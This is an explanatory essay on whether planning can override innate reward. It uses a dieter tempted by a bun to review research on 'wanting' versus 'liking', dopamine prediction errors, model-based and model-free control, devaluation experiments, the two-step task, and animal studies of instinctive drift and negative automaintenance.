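# Can planning override the innate reward system?

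## What would it mean for planning to override reward?

In psychology and neuroscience, planning means choosing an action by working out what it would lead to and what that result would be worth. People do this, and other animals do to some degree. They also have an innate reward system, which consists of the inborn circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that determine which outcomes count as good or bad, and the dopamine system, through which those outcomes shape later behaviour. Planning and the reward system often agree, as when a hungry person plans a meal, eats it and enjoys it. They conflict when someone foresees that the thing she feels drawn to will deprive her of something she cares about more.

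A hungry dieter passes a bakery on her way to work. She smells the bread, her mouth waters and she slows down, but she walks on without buying anything. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) uses a similar case, with a cream bun as the temptation. Whether the dieter's planning has overridden her reward system depends on which of three things happened.

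She may have acted against the urge, and kept walking even though the bun attracted her as strongly when she left as when she arrived. To show this kind of override, a researcher needs to measure both what she did and how strongly the bun still attracted her while she did it.

She may instead have changed the urge by thinking. Suppose she dwelt on how greasy the cream would feel, and the bun stopped appealing to her. She would behave just as if she had resisted the urge, so the evidence has to show that the urge itself weakened because of what she thought.

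Or she may have acted from a motive that did not come from reward. Perhaps she had promised her brother to keep to the diet, and did so because she thought she ought to, without looking forward to pride, relief or his approval. Watching her walk past the shop won't settle where her motive came from, since a hidden reward would produce the same behavior.

"Override" can mean any of these, and the answer may depend on which is meant. A dieter could walk past the bun every morning for a year and still find it just as attractive. She could also do so purely for the pleasure of fitting into her old clothes, in which case she has acted against an urge, but for a larger reward.

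### What is innate and what is learned

The dieter was born with a nervous system for which sweet and fatty tastes are good when she is hungry. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025) calls such outcomes primary reinforcers, which are things an animal will work to get or avoid without having learned to. His examples include the taste of food during hunger, a pleasant touch, and pain. He suggests that there may be about 100 of them, each specified by different genes, though this is a rough estimate and part of his own theory. Everything else that attracts or repels, such as a bakery's sign or paper bag, gets its force by association with a primary reinforcer. Rolls calls these secondary reinforcers, and the worth they acquire is learned value.

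On his account genes mostly specify goals and leave the actions open. That is economical. No gene could carry instructions for finding a bakery and paying by card, but a gene that helps to make sugar taste good gives the animal a reason to learn whatever actions lead to sugar in the place where it happens to live. (Why natural selection favoured a taste for sugar is a separate matter from what the dieter finds rewarding, which is the sweetness.)

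A few actions are innate too. The spinal cord and brainstem pull a hand away from a hot pan and change heart rate. Animals approach things that predict food and withdraw from things that predict harm. Dayan and colleagues describe this inborn repertoire as "somewhat rigid and impoverished", consisting largely of approach and withdrawal that end in eating something or getting rid of it.

Learning might protect the dieter in at least two ways. She could lose the association between this street and pastry, for instance if the bakery closed and a bank replaced it. Learning might also stop her from finding sugar pleasant when she is hungry, but that would be a much deeper change, because it would alter a response she never learned.

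The value of an innate reward changes with the state of the body. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, tracks that state and helps to produce hunger and thirst. In the model of behaviour in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, the value of food depends on the animal's reserves as well as on the food, so without hunger the value is zero, however much food there is. Rolls also stresses that eating one food lowers the reward value of that food in particular, so the eater switches to another and gets a wider range of nutrients. For example, someone who has refused more potatoes may still accept dessert.

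### "Wanting" and "liking"

Wanting a bun and liking it can occur separately in the brain, although they mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. Researchers put the words in quotation marks when they mean the separate components. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward or its cue, and "liking" is the pleasure of the reward itself.

The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, is enough to produce a basic "liking" reaction to food. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, a review of research on appetite, describes rats whose forebrains had been surgically disconnected from the brainstem, and infants born without most of the forebrain. Both still make the characteristic facial expressions in response to a sweet taste. The forebrain also contributes, since morphine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, increases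 these positive reactions to food. A related drug injected there makes animals eat voraciously, especially sweet and fatty foods.

Dopamine is popularly known as the chemical of pleasure. The dopamine cells that matter here lie in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and send their fibres forward to the nucleus accumbens and the rest of the striatum, a large structure involved in selecting actions. Roy Wise and others proposed the influential hypothesis that these cells mediate the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, though Wise later withdrew it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested the hypothesis directly. They used a toxin that kills dopamine cells to remove up to 99 per cent of the dopamine from the striatum of rats, then dripped liquids into the rats' mouths and recorded their facial reactions. The rats reacted normally to sugar and to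 bitter quinine. They could still learn to dislike a taste, and a tranquilliser that makes food more palatable to ordinary rats also made it more palatable to them.

Yet rats with damage of this kind typically stop eating and drinking. They can walk, chew and swallow under at least some conditions, but they will starve beside a full dish unless someone feeds them artificially. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for "wanting" rewards but not for "liking" them.

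A rat's facial expressions are only indirect evidence of pleasure, and the two authors say that reward need not involve any conscious feeling. But the distinction between wanting and enjoying matters for the dieter however we interpret the rat's face. The smell from the bakery may make her want the bun more than she would enjoy it. If thinking about grease makes the bun less appealing, we still need to find out whether she wants it less, would enjoy it less, or both.

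### Two ways of valuing an action

A brain could use either memory or calculation to judge how much going into the bakery is worth. Researchers borrow their account of both methods from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn which actions bring the most reward. Drummond and Niv describe the two methods side by side in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*.

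The method that relies on memory keeps one number for each action and corrects it after each experience. Write V for the stored value, r for the reward that has just arrived, and η (the Greek letter eta) for a learning rate between 0 and 1. The rule is

V ← V + η(r − V)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. V rises when the bun is better than expected, because the error is positive, and falls when the bun is worse. Suppose the dieter has never been to this bakery, a good bun gives a reward of 1, and η is 0.2. On her fourth visit, the shop has sold out.

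| Visit | Reward | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.488 | −0.488 | 0.39 |

With more good buns, V approaches 1 and the errors approach zero. Dayan and colleagues use the same rule for the value of a situation and the value of an action, except that an action's value changes only when the animal takes that action. So the dieter who never goes in never corrects that value.

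A small extension explains how places and moments that contain no food become attractive. The learner compares the old value with the immediate reward plus the stored value of wherever it has arrived, rather than with the immediate reward alone. Suppose the dieter turns a corner and sees the shop front, which has a value of 0.36 after two visits. The corner offers no food, but reaching the shop front counts as a gain of 0.36, so with η at 0.2 the corner acquires a value of 0.072. With repetition, earlier points on the route gain value in the same way, one step at a time.

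Dopamine cells behave much as if they signalled the prediction error. In the recordings summarised in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the cells fire more when a reward is better than predicted, do not respond to a fully predicted reward, and fire less when a reward is worse than predicted. If the reward comes late, their firing dips when it was due and rises when it arrives. This match between the cells' firing and the equation is the main reason to think that brains do something like the calculation in the table.

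The match is not exact. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the hypothesis that dopamine signals reward prediction errors influential but "not without controversy". Berridge and Robinson's rats learned a new dislike with almost no dopamine in the striatum, so some learning about outcomes does not need the signal. Other work suggests that the signal covers more than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats that were learning, without any reward, which neutral cue followed which, and the release tracked prediction errors there too. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, describe value-free dopamine signals about actions.

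The fixed learning rate is also a simplification. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learned per reward grew in proportion to the time between rewards. Mice therefore learned about as much from ten rewards spread over an hour as from twenty in the same time, whereas a rule that adds the same fraction of the error on every trial predicts more learning from twenty. The formula still helps explain what a stored value is, but it is not a complete account of how dopamine works.

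The method that relies on calculation, planning, keeps no such number. The planner works out what an action might lead to and adds up the possibilities:

planned value of an action = sum over its possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its present worth)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the dieter thinks going in has a 90 per cent chance of getting her a bun and will otherwise get her nothing. She is hungry, so the taste of the bun is worth 1 to her, but she also foresees breaking her diet, which she values at −0.7. A bun is therefore worth 0.3 overall, and going in is worth 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. She values keeping to her diet by walking on at 0.4, so planning favours walking on. If she has eaten there often, though, the stored value of going in may be close to 1, because it is based on many pleasant mornings from before the diet.

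Now suppose that a colleague gives her a large breakfast on the way. The value of a bun's taste drops to 0, and the planned value of going in falls at once to 0.9 × −0.7, or −0.63. The stored value cannot change until she goes in and finds the bun disappointing. Drummond and Niv explain that a stored value is a single total with no record of its parts, so the part that has changed cannot be removed. Planning can adjust to such changes, but it gets harder the further ahead it looks. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe it as searching a tree of possible futures, where each further step multiplies the branches until they exceed the limits of attention and working memory. Researchers call control by planned values model-based, because it needs a mental model of the world, and control by stored values model-free. Experiments on rats and people suggest that both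 operate and that they compete.

In the formulas, both sides of that competition depend on reward, which enters the stored value as r and the planned value as present worth, so they do not support reading it as a contest between reason and reward. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* lists a reward function, which defines how rewarding each outcome is, among the basic elements of any such decision problem, and planning and learning from past results are both ways of solving it. A planner who leaves the bun alone because she foresees a better outcome is still relying on reward, but she uses more current information and looks further ahead. She may really be acting against an urge, but that is not evidence of a motive from outside the reward system.

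The formulas don't rule out such a motive either. A modeller can assign a value to keeping a promise as easily as to drinking cream. It is still an open question whether any of those values, in an actual brain, comes from a source other than innate reward and the learning built on it. Rolls argues that multi-step reasoning allows people to defer rewards and even to choose against the interests of their genes, as when someone forgoes children for the sake of music. But that person may love music, so the example doesn't establish a motive free of reward.

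### Pavlovian responses and instrumental actions

Stored and planned values both concern actions that an animal could either take or not take. The dieter's watering mouth is different, because she did not learn to salivate as a way to get buns.

Psychologists distinguish Pavlovian from instrumental conditioning by what the experimenter arranges. In Pavlovian conditioning, named after Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs, a signal such as a bell predicts meat, which comes whatever the dog does, and the dog starts to salivate at the bell. In instrumental conditioning, the food comes only if the animal does something, such as pressing a lever, and the animal learns to press because pressing brings food. A Pavlovian response is an inborn reaction to a cue, usually a learned one, that predicts reward or harm. The animal makes this response regardless of what it achieves. *Reframing dopamine* gives the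 usual pairings of approach and engagement with cues that predict something good, and of withdrawal and inhibition with cues that predict something bad.

An everyday example illustrates the idea in *Pavlovian impatience*, a paper on why immediate rewards are so tempting. Someone who declines a drink because she wants to be rested tomorrow is acting instrumentally. If the sight of the glass is enough to make her take a sip, the sip is Pavlovian. It is often impossible to tell the two apart from the movement alone, and Dayan and colleagues note that almost every conditioning experiment involves both. A dieter who steps towards a bakery door may be going to buy a bun, or the smell may be drawing her there even though she doesn't plan to buy anything. One way to find out would be to make the step useless or counterproductive and see whether she still takes it.

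Dayan and colleagues think this kind of response explains much of what people call weakness of will. They propose that the Pavlovian and instrumental systems can share the same goals but direct different actions at them. An animal that has seen a light come on before food will learn to press a lever to switch the light on, which is instrumental, and will also walk up to the light once it is lit, which is Pavlovian. The light is valuable in both cases. This differs from a common view, which they attribute to the economists George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, that an emotional system with short-term goals conflicts with a deliberative system that also has long-term ones. On Dayan and colleagues' account, Pavlovian behaviour looks short-sighted because its main action is to approach whatever is physically within reach. In the dieter's case, it could interrupt her walk to work or bend her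 whole route towards the shop. They do not claim that it accounts for all impatience, since people also discount the future steeply in abstract choices, where there is nothing to approach.

A habit can look as automatic as a Pavlovian response, but it is learned differently. If the dieter used to buy a bun every Friday, she may find herself at the counter one Friday without having decided to go there. She first learned to go in because it got her a bun, but now the cue sets off the action whether or not she still wants one.

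## When do people and animals plan, and when do they act from habit?

A dieter who goes to a bakery for a bun on a Friday may have planned the trip, or the day and the street may have triggered an old routine. Her behavior looks the same either way, so psychologists tell the two apart by making the bun worthless to her and seeing whether she still goes. She should stay away if she had been going because she expected to enjoy the bun, but if she had been going from habit, she should still go, though she might not eat it.

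### Spoiling the reward

Researchers call this test outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then taught each rat to dislike one of the two foods. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the method, in which the rat eats the food and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. In the 1981 experiment, one group came to dislike the food it had pressed for. A control group came to dislike the free food, and later tests confirmed that its aversion was about as strong. When the rats went back to the lever, the first group pressed less than the controls.

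The lever produced no food during this test, a procedure psychologists call extinction. If pellets had come, the rats could have learned to press less by eating them and finding them unpleasant, and the drop in pressing would have shown only that rats learn from bad experiences. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two facts they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

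A made-up example shows why stored values can't do this. Suppose pressing has a stored value of 1 because it has always brought a pellet worth 1. The rat then falls ill after eating pellets, and a pellet is now worth −1. Doing nothing is worth 0. A rat that plans works out that pressing will bring a pellet, values pressing at −1 and stops at once. A rat that relies on the stored value still values pressing at 1, so it keeps pressing until further presses correct that value. The table uses a learning rate of 0.2.

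| Presses since the illness | Stored value if pellets still come | Stored value if nothing comes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.18 | 0.41 |

If pressing still delivers pellets, the rat has to get four of them before it values pressing less than doing nothing. If no pellets come, the value of pressing falls more slowly, and at the same rate as for a control rat that still likes its pellets. Two groups of rats that used only stored values would therefore press equally often in extinction, but Adams and Dickinson's groups pressed at different rates.

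Balleine and colleagues also had thirsty rats work for sugar water. Some rats got the injection straight afterwards, which put them off the sugar water, and others got it six hours later, too late to have that effect. When both groups could earn sugar water again, they began working at a similar rate, but the rats with the aversion quickly cut back.

Rats do not always stop working for a food as soon as it has been paired with illness. In several earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, rats that had been ill only once kept pressing for sugar until they tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Robert Rescorla, however, found that responding dropped without a second taste. A rat may know that an action leads to a food and still need to find out what the food is now worth.

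After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a food that has been spoiled, but after extensive training they may keep pressing for pellets they would refuse to eat. In *Actions and habits* (1985), Dickinson argued that this habit forms because a well-trained rat presses and gets food at steady rates, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less. On this account, the amount of training as such does not produce the habit. In support, he pointed out that even brief training favours habits if the rat's rate of pressing has little effect on its rate of reward.

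Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, report a result that fits his explanation. They rewarded rats after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing earned more food. The rats remained sensitive to devaluation despite long training, and seemed to become more so.

### Five failures to create a habit

Although everyone has habits, researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce one in the laboratory by making people repeat an action. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then fed them one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The people trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack. For years, this was the only experiment of its kind.

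de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to get the same effect. In one of them, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a white square warned of an electric shock to the wrist, set at a level they found annoying but not painful. Some students had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then unplugged the electrodes on one wrist while the student watched. Anyone who had formed a habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the unplugged wrist, and longer practice should have made this more common. It didn't. Nor did longer practice produce stronger habits when the researchers replaced the shock with a loud noise, or when people worked for coins that were worth points.

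The other two attempts repeated the snack experiment, with 64 and 51 people, and also failed. In one of them, people trained for three days agreed more strongly than people trained for one day that they had pressed without having to remember to, but they adjusted to the change in the snacks just as well. In a final test under time pressure, participants pressed about 22 times on average for things they still wanted and fewer than three times for things they didn't.

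De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people lack habits. People in all five experiments made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, so habits may have been present, but more training didn't make those responses more common. Three days of training may also be too short to form a habit. A diary study they cite found that new everyday habits took 66 days to form on average, with a range of 18 to 254 days. Alternatively, habits may have formed, but participants could easily override them because they were in a quiet room with one easy task. Tricomi's participants worked inside a noisy brain scanner, which may have left them less attention for overriding habits.

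Newer methods have had more success at producing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports an experiment in which people played a phone game during their daily lives, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. Oddly, the most engaged players, who got the most training and the most rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) presents a task that produced inflexible responses within about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one version and about 30 per cent in another, and they haven't yet compared the results with people's habits outside the laboratory.

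All these tests also have trouble distinguishing strong habits from poor planning, because either can make someone keep working for a worthless outcome. De Wit and colleagues give the example of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often do badly on devaluation tests. In one study, their errors were correlated with poor knowledge of which action led to which outcome, but not with how well they knew which action to take for each cue. This suggests that their planning was impaired and that their habits may have been no stronger than other people's.

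### A game with rockets

A researcher can make a food unappealing to a rat only a limited number of times. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a gambling game, now known as the two-step task, in which the value of each option changes slightly every round. Players therefore face many small changes in value instead of one large one. The original game used Tibetan characters as labels. *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* (van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar, 2021) used a version with a story about space travel, which is easier to follow.

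The player chooses one of two rockets. Rocket A flies to the red planet 70 per cent of the time and to the blue planet 30 per cent of the time. Rocket B does the reverse. Researchers call the usual flights common transitions and the unusual ones rare transitions. On each planet the player chooses one of two aliens, who gives her either money or nothing.

Suppose she takes rocket A, lands on the blue planet, where A rarely goes, and wins money there. If she repeats whatever was followed by reward, she will take rocket A again. If she plans, she will take rocket B, because she now values the blue planet more and B usually goes there. Both methods lead to the same choice after a common transition, so only her choices after rare ones show which method she is using.

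| What happened on the last round | Choice from stored values | Choice from planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common transition, win | Same rocket | Same rocket |
| Rare transition, win | Same rocket | Other rocket |
| Common transition, no win | Other rocket | Other rocket |
| Rare transition, no win | Other rocket | Same rocket |

The entries are tendencies, since players also choose partly at random. To see how strong they are, suppose that every alien and both rockets start with a value of 0.5, that a win is worth 1, and that the learning rate is again 0.2. The win on the blue planet raises that alien's value to 0.6. The planned values are then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 for rocket A and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57 for rocket B, so planning favours B. The stored values favour A, because in the simplest version of the rule the final reward counts directly towards the rocket that the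 player took, which raises A to 0.6 and leaves B at 0.5.

Daw and colleagues allowed for people who do both. They combined the two estimates with a weight, w, that lies between 0 and 1:

combined value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

A player with a w of 1 only plans, and a player with a w of 0 uses only stored values. In the example, the two rockets have equal value when w is about 0.71. A player with a lower w will tend to take rocket A again.

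Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. After a win they were more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected if they relied on stored values. But this effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which matters only to someone who uses knowledge of where each option leads. The median weight on planning (w) was 0.39, so stored values had somewhat more influence than planning. The effect of reward was positive in 14 of the 17 people, and the effect that indicates planning was positive in 10.

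Daw and colleagues used a scanner to track blood oxygen in the players' brains, an indirect measure of brain activity. They expected prediction errors in the ventral striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens, to reflect stored values alone. The errors also reflected planned values, more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. The scanner didn't measure dopamine, so this doesn't prove that the dopamine signal itself reflects planned values. But what people foresee seems to affect one of the reward system's own signals, which makes it harder to think of planning as separate from that system.

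### What tips the balance

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that behavior is controlled by whichever method, planning or habit, currently gives the more certain estimate of an action's value. Planning makes good use of a few experiences, because a planner can combine facts learned on different occasions. But a long search through possible futures introduces errors, and more practice doesn't remove them all. Habit relies on stored values, which are unreliable at first because each one needs many corrections, but become dependable if the world stays the same. On this account, a newcomer to a town would plan her route to work, while someone who has lived there for ten years could mostly walk it without thinking.

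This explains why rats lose their sensitivity to devaluation with long training. It also explains why Daw and colleagues let the payoffs in their game drift. When values keep changing, stored values never become very reliable, so people have a reason to keep planning. It also implies that planning should keep control longest over the last action before a reward, because there is only one step to foresee. Rats do seem to adjust that action more readily. In the experiments with sugar and illness, they pushed open the flap in front of the food less often even when they pressed the lever as much as before. But Balleine and colleagues attribute this to a Pavlovian influence close to the food, so it is weak evidence that certainty determines whether planning or habit controls an action.

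Planning also takes effort, which people seem to weigh against the reward. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) had people play a game in which they travelled to planets for treasure. On easy rounds, they picked one of three spaceships, each of which always flew to its own planet. On hard rounds, they first picked a space station, which determined which two of those spaceships they could choose between. The planets and rewards were the same in both. As the researchers had predicted, people planned less on the hard rounds, where planning meant thinking a step further ahead. In an earlier study, the same researchers raised the rewards at stake, and people planned more, but only in a game where planning was likely to earn more.

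That condition matters for Daw and colleagues' result. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) reports simulations of their original two-step task in which planners did no better than players who used stored values. Someone who scored a w of 0.39 may have been able to plan but had no good reason to. Researchers have since built versions that reward planning more, and *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) uses data from both kinds of task.

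*When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 140 students could learn from experience how much planning a situation calls for. The students played a game with two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to the red planet and the other to the purple one. A player who has just found treasure on the purple planet can choose the same ship again if she sees the same pair, but if she sees the other pair, she has to work out which ship goes to purple. In the first half of the experiment, one group saw the same pair again on 80 per cent of rounds, while for the other group the pair changed on 80 per cent. Nobody told them this. Both groups then played an identical second half, in which the pair changed half the time.

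The students who had faced frequent changes planned more in the second half, with an average w of 0.79, compared with 0.67 in the other group. But when Held and colleagues looked directly at how often students returned to a planet after a good or bad result, they found no reliable difference between the groups. The evidence for the effect therefore depends on fitting a particular model to the choices, and a replication would be useful.

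People also plan in tasks closer to everyday life. In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments* (2026), Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool had people collect coins from treasure chests on three islands. Each chest gave fewer coins the longer they stayed, and they could take a boat elsewhere. Participants roughly followed a simple rule based only on past rewards, which is to leave when the next handful of coins would fall below the average. But they also left earlier when they expected the other islands to be rich, especially if they were people who planned more when choosing a boat. So planning can lead people to leave a source that still gives rewards when they expect to do better elsewhere.

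Stress seems to make people rely less on planning. Otto and colleagues reported in 2013 that stress could impair planning in the two-step task, and that people with more working memory were less affected. Another group found that stress made people rely more on stored values, but only after bad outcomes. De Wit and colleagues cite an experiment in which stressed people did worse on a devaluation test. These results don't show whether stress strengthens habits or mainly makes it harder to think ahead.

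Van Swieten and colleagues tested the effect of hunger more directly. They tested 32 people twice, about a week apart, once after 14 hours without food and once after a full breakfast. When people were hungry, past rewards had more influence on which rocket they chose. Their planning scores were almost the same in both sessions, although with so few people the experiment couldn't rule out a small change in either direction. The researchers' computer model also showed faster learning from reward when people were hungry and no change in the weight they gave to planning.

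This result may not apply to a dieter who skips breakfast, because the participants were playing for pennies rather than food. If it did apply, her ability to foresee the consequences would be intact, but past rewards would influence her more. Hunger may affect planning quite differently when the reward is food, because it changes what the food is worth. The hungry participants also won more points than they did after breakfast, which is hard to interpret because the choice of strategy makes so little difference to the winnings in this game.

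### Are there really two methods?

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that much of the apparent use of stored values in the two-step task comes from people misunderstanding the game. For example, a player might believe that rocket A makes the aliens more generous. If she wins after a rare transition and takes rocket A again, the analysis counts this as evidence for stored values, although she was planning from a false idea of how the game works. When Feher da Silva and Hare gave people a fuller story about magic carpets that explained every part of the game, most of the players' choices looked like planning. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making*, a study of women with post-traumatic stress disorder, used the same story to make sure its participants understood the task.

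An experiment in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) shows how much instructions affect whether people plan. The game used coloured shapes, and the researchers didn't tell 21 of the participants that the colour of the first shape determined what came next. As a group, these people repeated choices that had been rewarded and showed no sign of planning. They may have been learning without a model, or some of them may have had a mistaken theory about the shapes.

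Other critics have pointed out that the opposite mistake is also possible, since a sufficiently elaborate set of stored values can produce choices that look planned. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) adds that small changes to the game can alter what each method predicts, so researchers can't use the pattern in the table of rockets to tell the methods apart in every version.

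Researchers who use the task have some answers. Van Swieten and colleagues compared each person's play on two days, so a player who misunderstood the game should have misunderstood it on both. They concede, though, that hungry people may have paid less attention to the instructions. Held and colleagues reply that using a wrong model also takes effort, so it still makes sense to ask when people make that effort. These replies support comparisons between conditions better than they support any absolute figure. It is reasonable to believe that some circumstances make people plan more than others, but much less reasonable to believe that people in general are 39 per cent planners.

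Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig raised a deeper objection in *Habits without values* (2019). On their view, habits don't contain stored values at all. An action becomes habitual because someone has done it often in a given situation, whether or not it went well. Write H for the strength of the habit and let a be 1 if she takes the action and 0 if she does something else. The rule is

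H ← H + η(a − H)

This rule has the same form as the rule for learning stored values, but it doesn't include reward. If the dieter goes to the bakery on five Fridays in a row, with η at 0.2, H rises from 0 to about 0.67, even if the buns are stale every time. She would need some other reason to go on the first few Fridays, which values can provide. Miller and colleagues group stored values with planning, as ways of pursuing good outcomes, and treat habit as separate from both.

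Several findings fit this view better than the usual one. If stored values were habits, people who rely on them in the two-step task should do worse on devaluation tests. De Wit and colleagues describe three studies that tested this, and none found a relation. People who planned more in the two-step task did adjust better to devaluation, so the task does seem to measure planning in much the same sense. In the phone experiment, an exploratory analysis linked the use of stored values to goal-directed behavior. Daw and colleagues' players generally tended to repeat their last choice whether or not it had won, as we would expect from a habit that doesn't depend on values. The value-free dopamine signals that Greenstreet and colleagues describe could help the brain learn such habits.

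But repetition alone can't fully explain habits, because Garr and colleagues' rats pressed the lever many times and remained goal-directed. Miller and colleagues allow for this by giving goals more weight when an animal's actions clearly affect what it gets, which is close to Dickinson's explanation. The two views are also hard to separate by experiment, because animals mostly repeat what has been rewarded. An overtrained rat that presses for spoiled pellets might be following an outdated value or just doing what it always does.

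### The same rewards either way

Whichever view is right, planning can override habit without overriding innate reward. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less because they had come to dislike the food after falling ill, and rats dislike illness innately. The rats that planned were acting on the new value their innate reward system gave the pellets, and planning let them do so sooner than habit would have. An overtrained rat that works for food it won't eat departs further from that value, and it does so without any foresight.

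In the two-step task, both values are also estimates of reward on the standard theory, so a player with a w of 1 is as interested in money as a player with a w of 0.

If the dieter remembers that she has already had a large breakfast and skips her usual Friday visit, planning has overridden a habit but not an urge, because she is full and the bun no longer appeals to her. The harder case is when she is hungry, the bun smells as good as ever, and she knows exactly why she shouldn't have it. The devaluation experiments can't show what happens then, because they remove the appeal of the outcome before the test begins.

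## Can knowing the consequences stop an innate response?

An experiment on whether foresight can stop an urge has to leave the urge in place. One way is to keep an animal hungry and its food appetising, but set up the experiment so that the animal's natural response to food prevents it from eating. An animal that understood this and could act on it would give up the response. Many animals keep responding, and people have trouble with milder versions of the same problem.

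### Trained animals that got worse

In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) reported failures from their business, which had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They tried to train one raccoon to put money in a piggy bank by giving it food for picking up a coin and dropping it into a metal box. It soon learned to pick up the coin, but it had trouble letting go. It would rub the coin against the inside of the box, pull it out again and clutch it for several seconds. Once it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food. Raccoons treat crayfish in much the same way, which may help to remove the shell.

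The pigs are more informative, because they began by doing the job well. They learned to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each reward, and at first they ran back and forth eagerly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig started to drop the coin on the way, root at it, toss it in the air and root at it again. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the rooting stronger, which is evidence against one explanation the trainers considered, that the pigs weren't hungry enough.

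Some of the chickens did something similar. The birds could earn food by pecking a plastic capsule off the end of a slide, but at least a fifth of them dragged the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor, as a chicken might do with a seed pod or an insect. Breland and Breland called this pattern instinctive drift. After long training, an animal's learned way of getting food gives way to its species' inborn ways, even if this delays or prevents the meal.

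These are anecdotes the trainers chose from a larger number of cases, with few counts and no control groups. The pigs had learned what to do, since they had done it for weeks. But nobody tested whether a pig that was rooting at a coin still expected food for depositing it.

### Pigeons that peck away their food

In 1968 Brown and Jenkins measured the same conflict in pigeons. They lit up a small disc, called a key, before giving a pigeon grain. The grain came whatever the bird did, so pecking the key achieved nothing. Even so, 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked it within 160 trials, and most started between the 20th and 40th trials, according to the review *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*.

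In 1969, Williams and Williams added a penalty. If the pigeon pecked the key, the light went off and no grain came, so a bird could get all the food by not pecking the key. According to Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi's *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (2014), most of the birds pecked less than they would have without the penalty, but they kept pecking and lost a good deal of food. Only one bird collected more than 90 per cent of the grain. Psychologists call this procedure negative automaintenance and have obtained similar results with rats and rabbits. When Williams and Williams provided another lit key that had no effect on the food, pigeons that couldn't stop pecking could peck that one instead.

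The penalty affected how the pigeons behaved but did not stop them pecking. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, showed each bird a red key, where pecking cancelled the grain, and a white key, where pecking made no difference. They matched how often grain followed the two colours, so that the birds had no other reason to treat them differently. The pecking may have persisted partly because pigeons make more than one kind of peck. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that rewards could change how often pigeons made long pecks but not how often they made short ones, and proposed that the short pecks come from the bird's normal way of feeding.

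Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested whether pecking the key could be a habit that birds such as pigeons learn from getting food by pecking. They force-fed chicks from hatching, so that the chicks never approached food or pecked at it. The chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food and made feeding movements at it, but they did not do so for a key that signalled sand.

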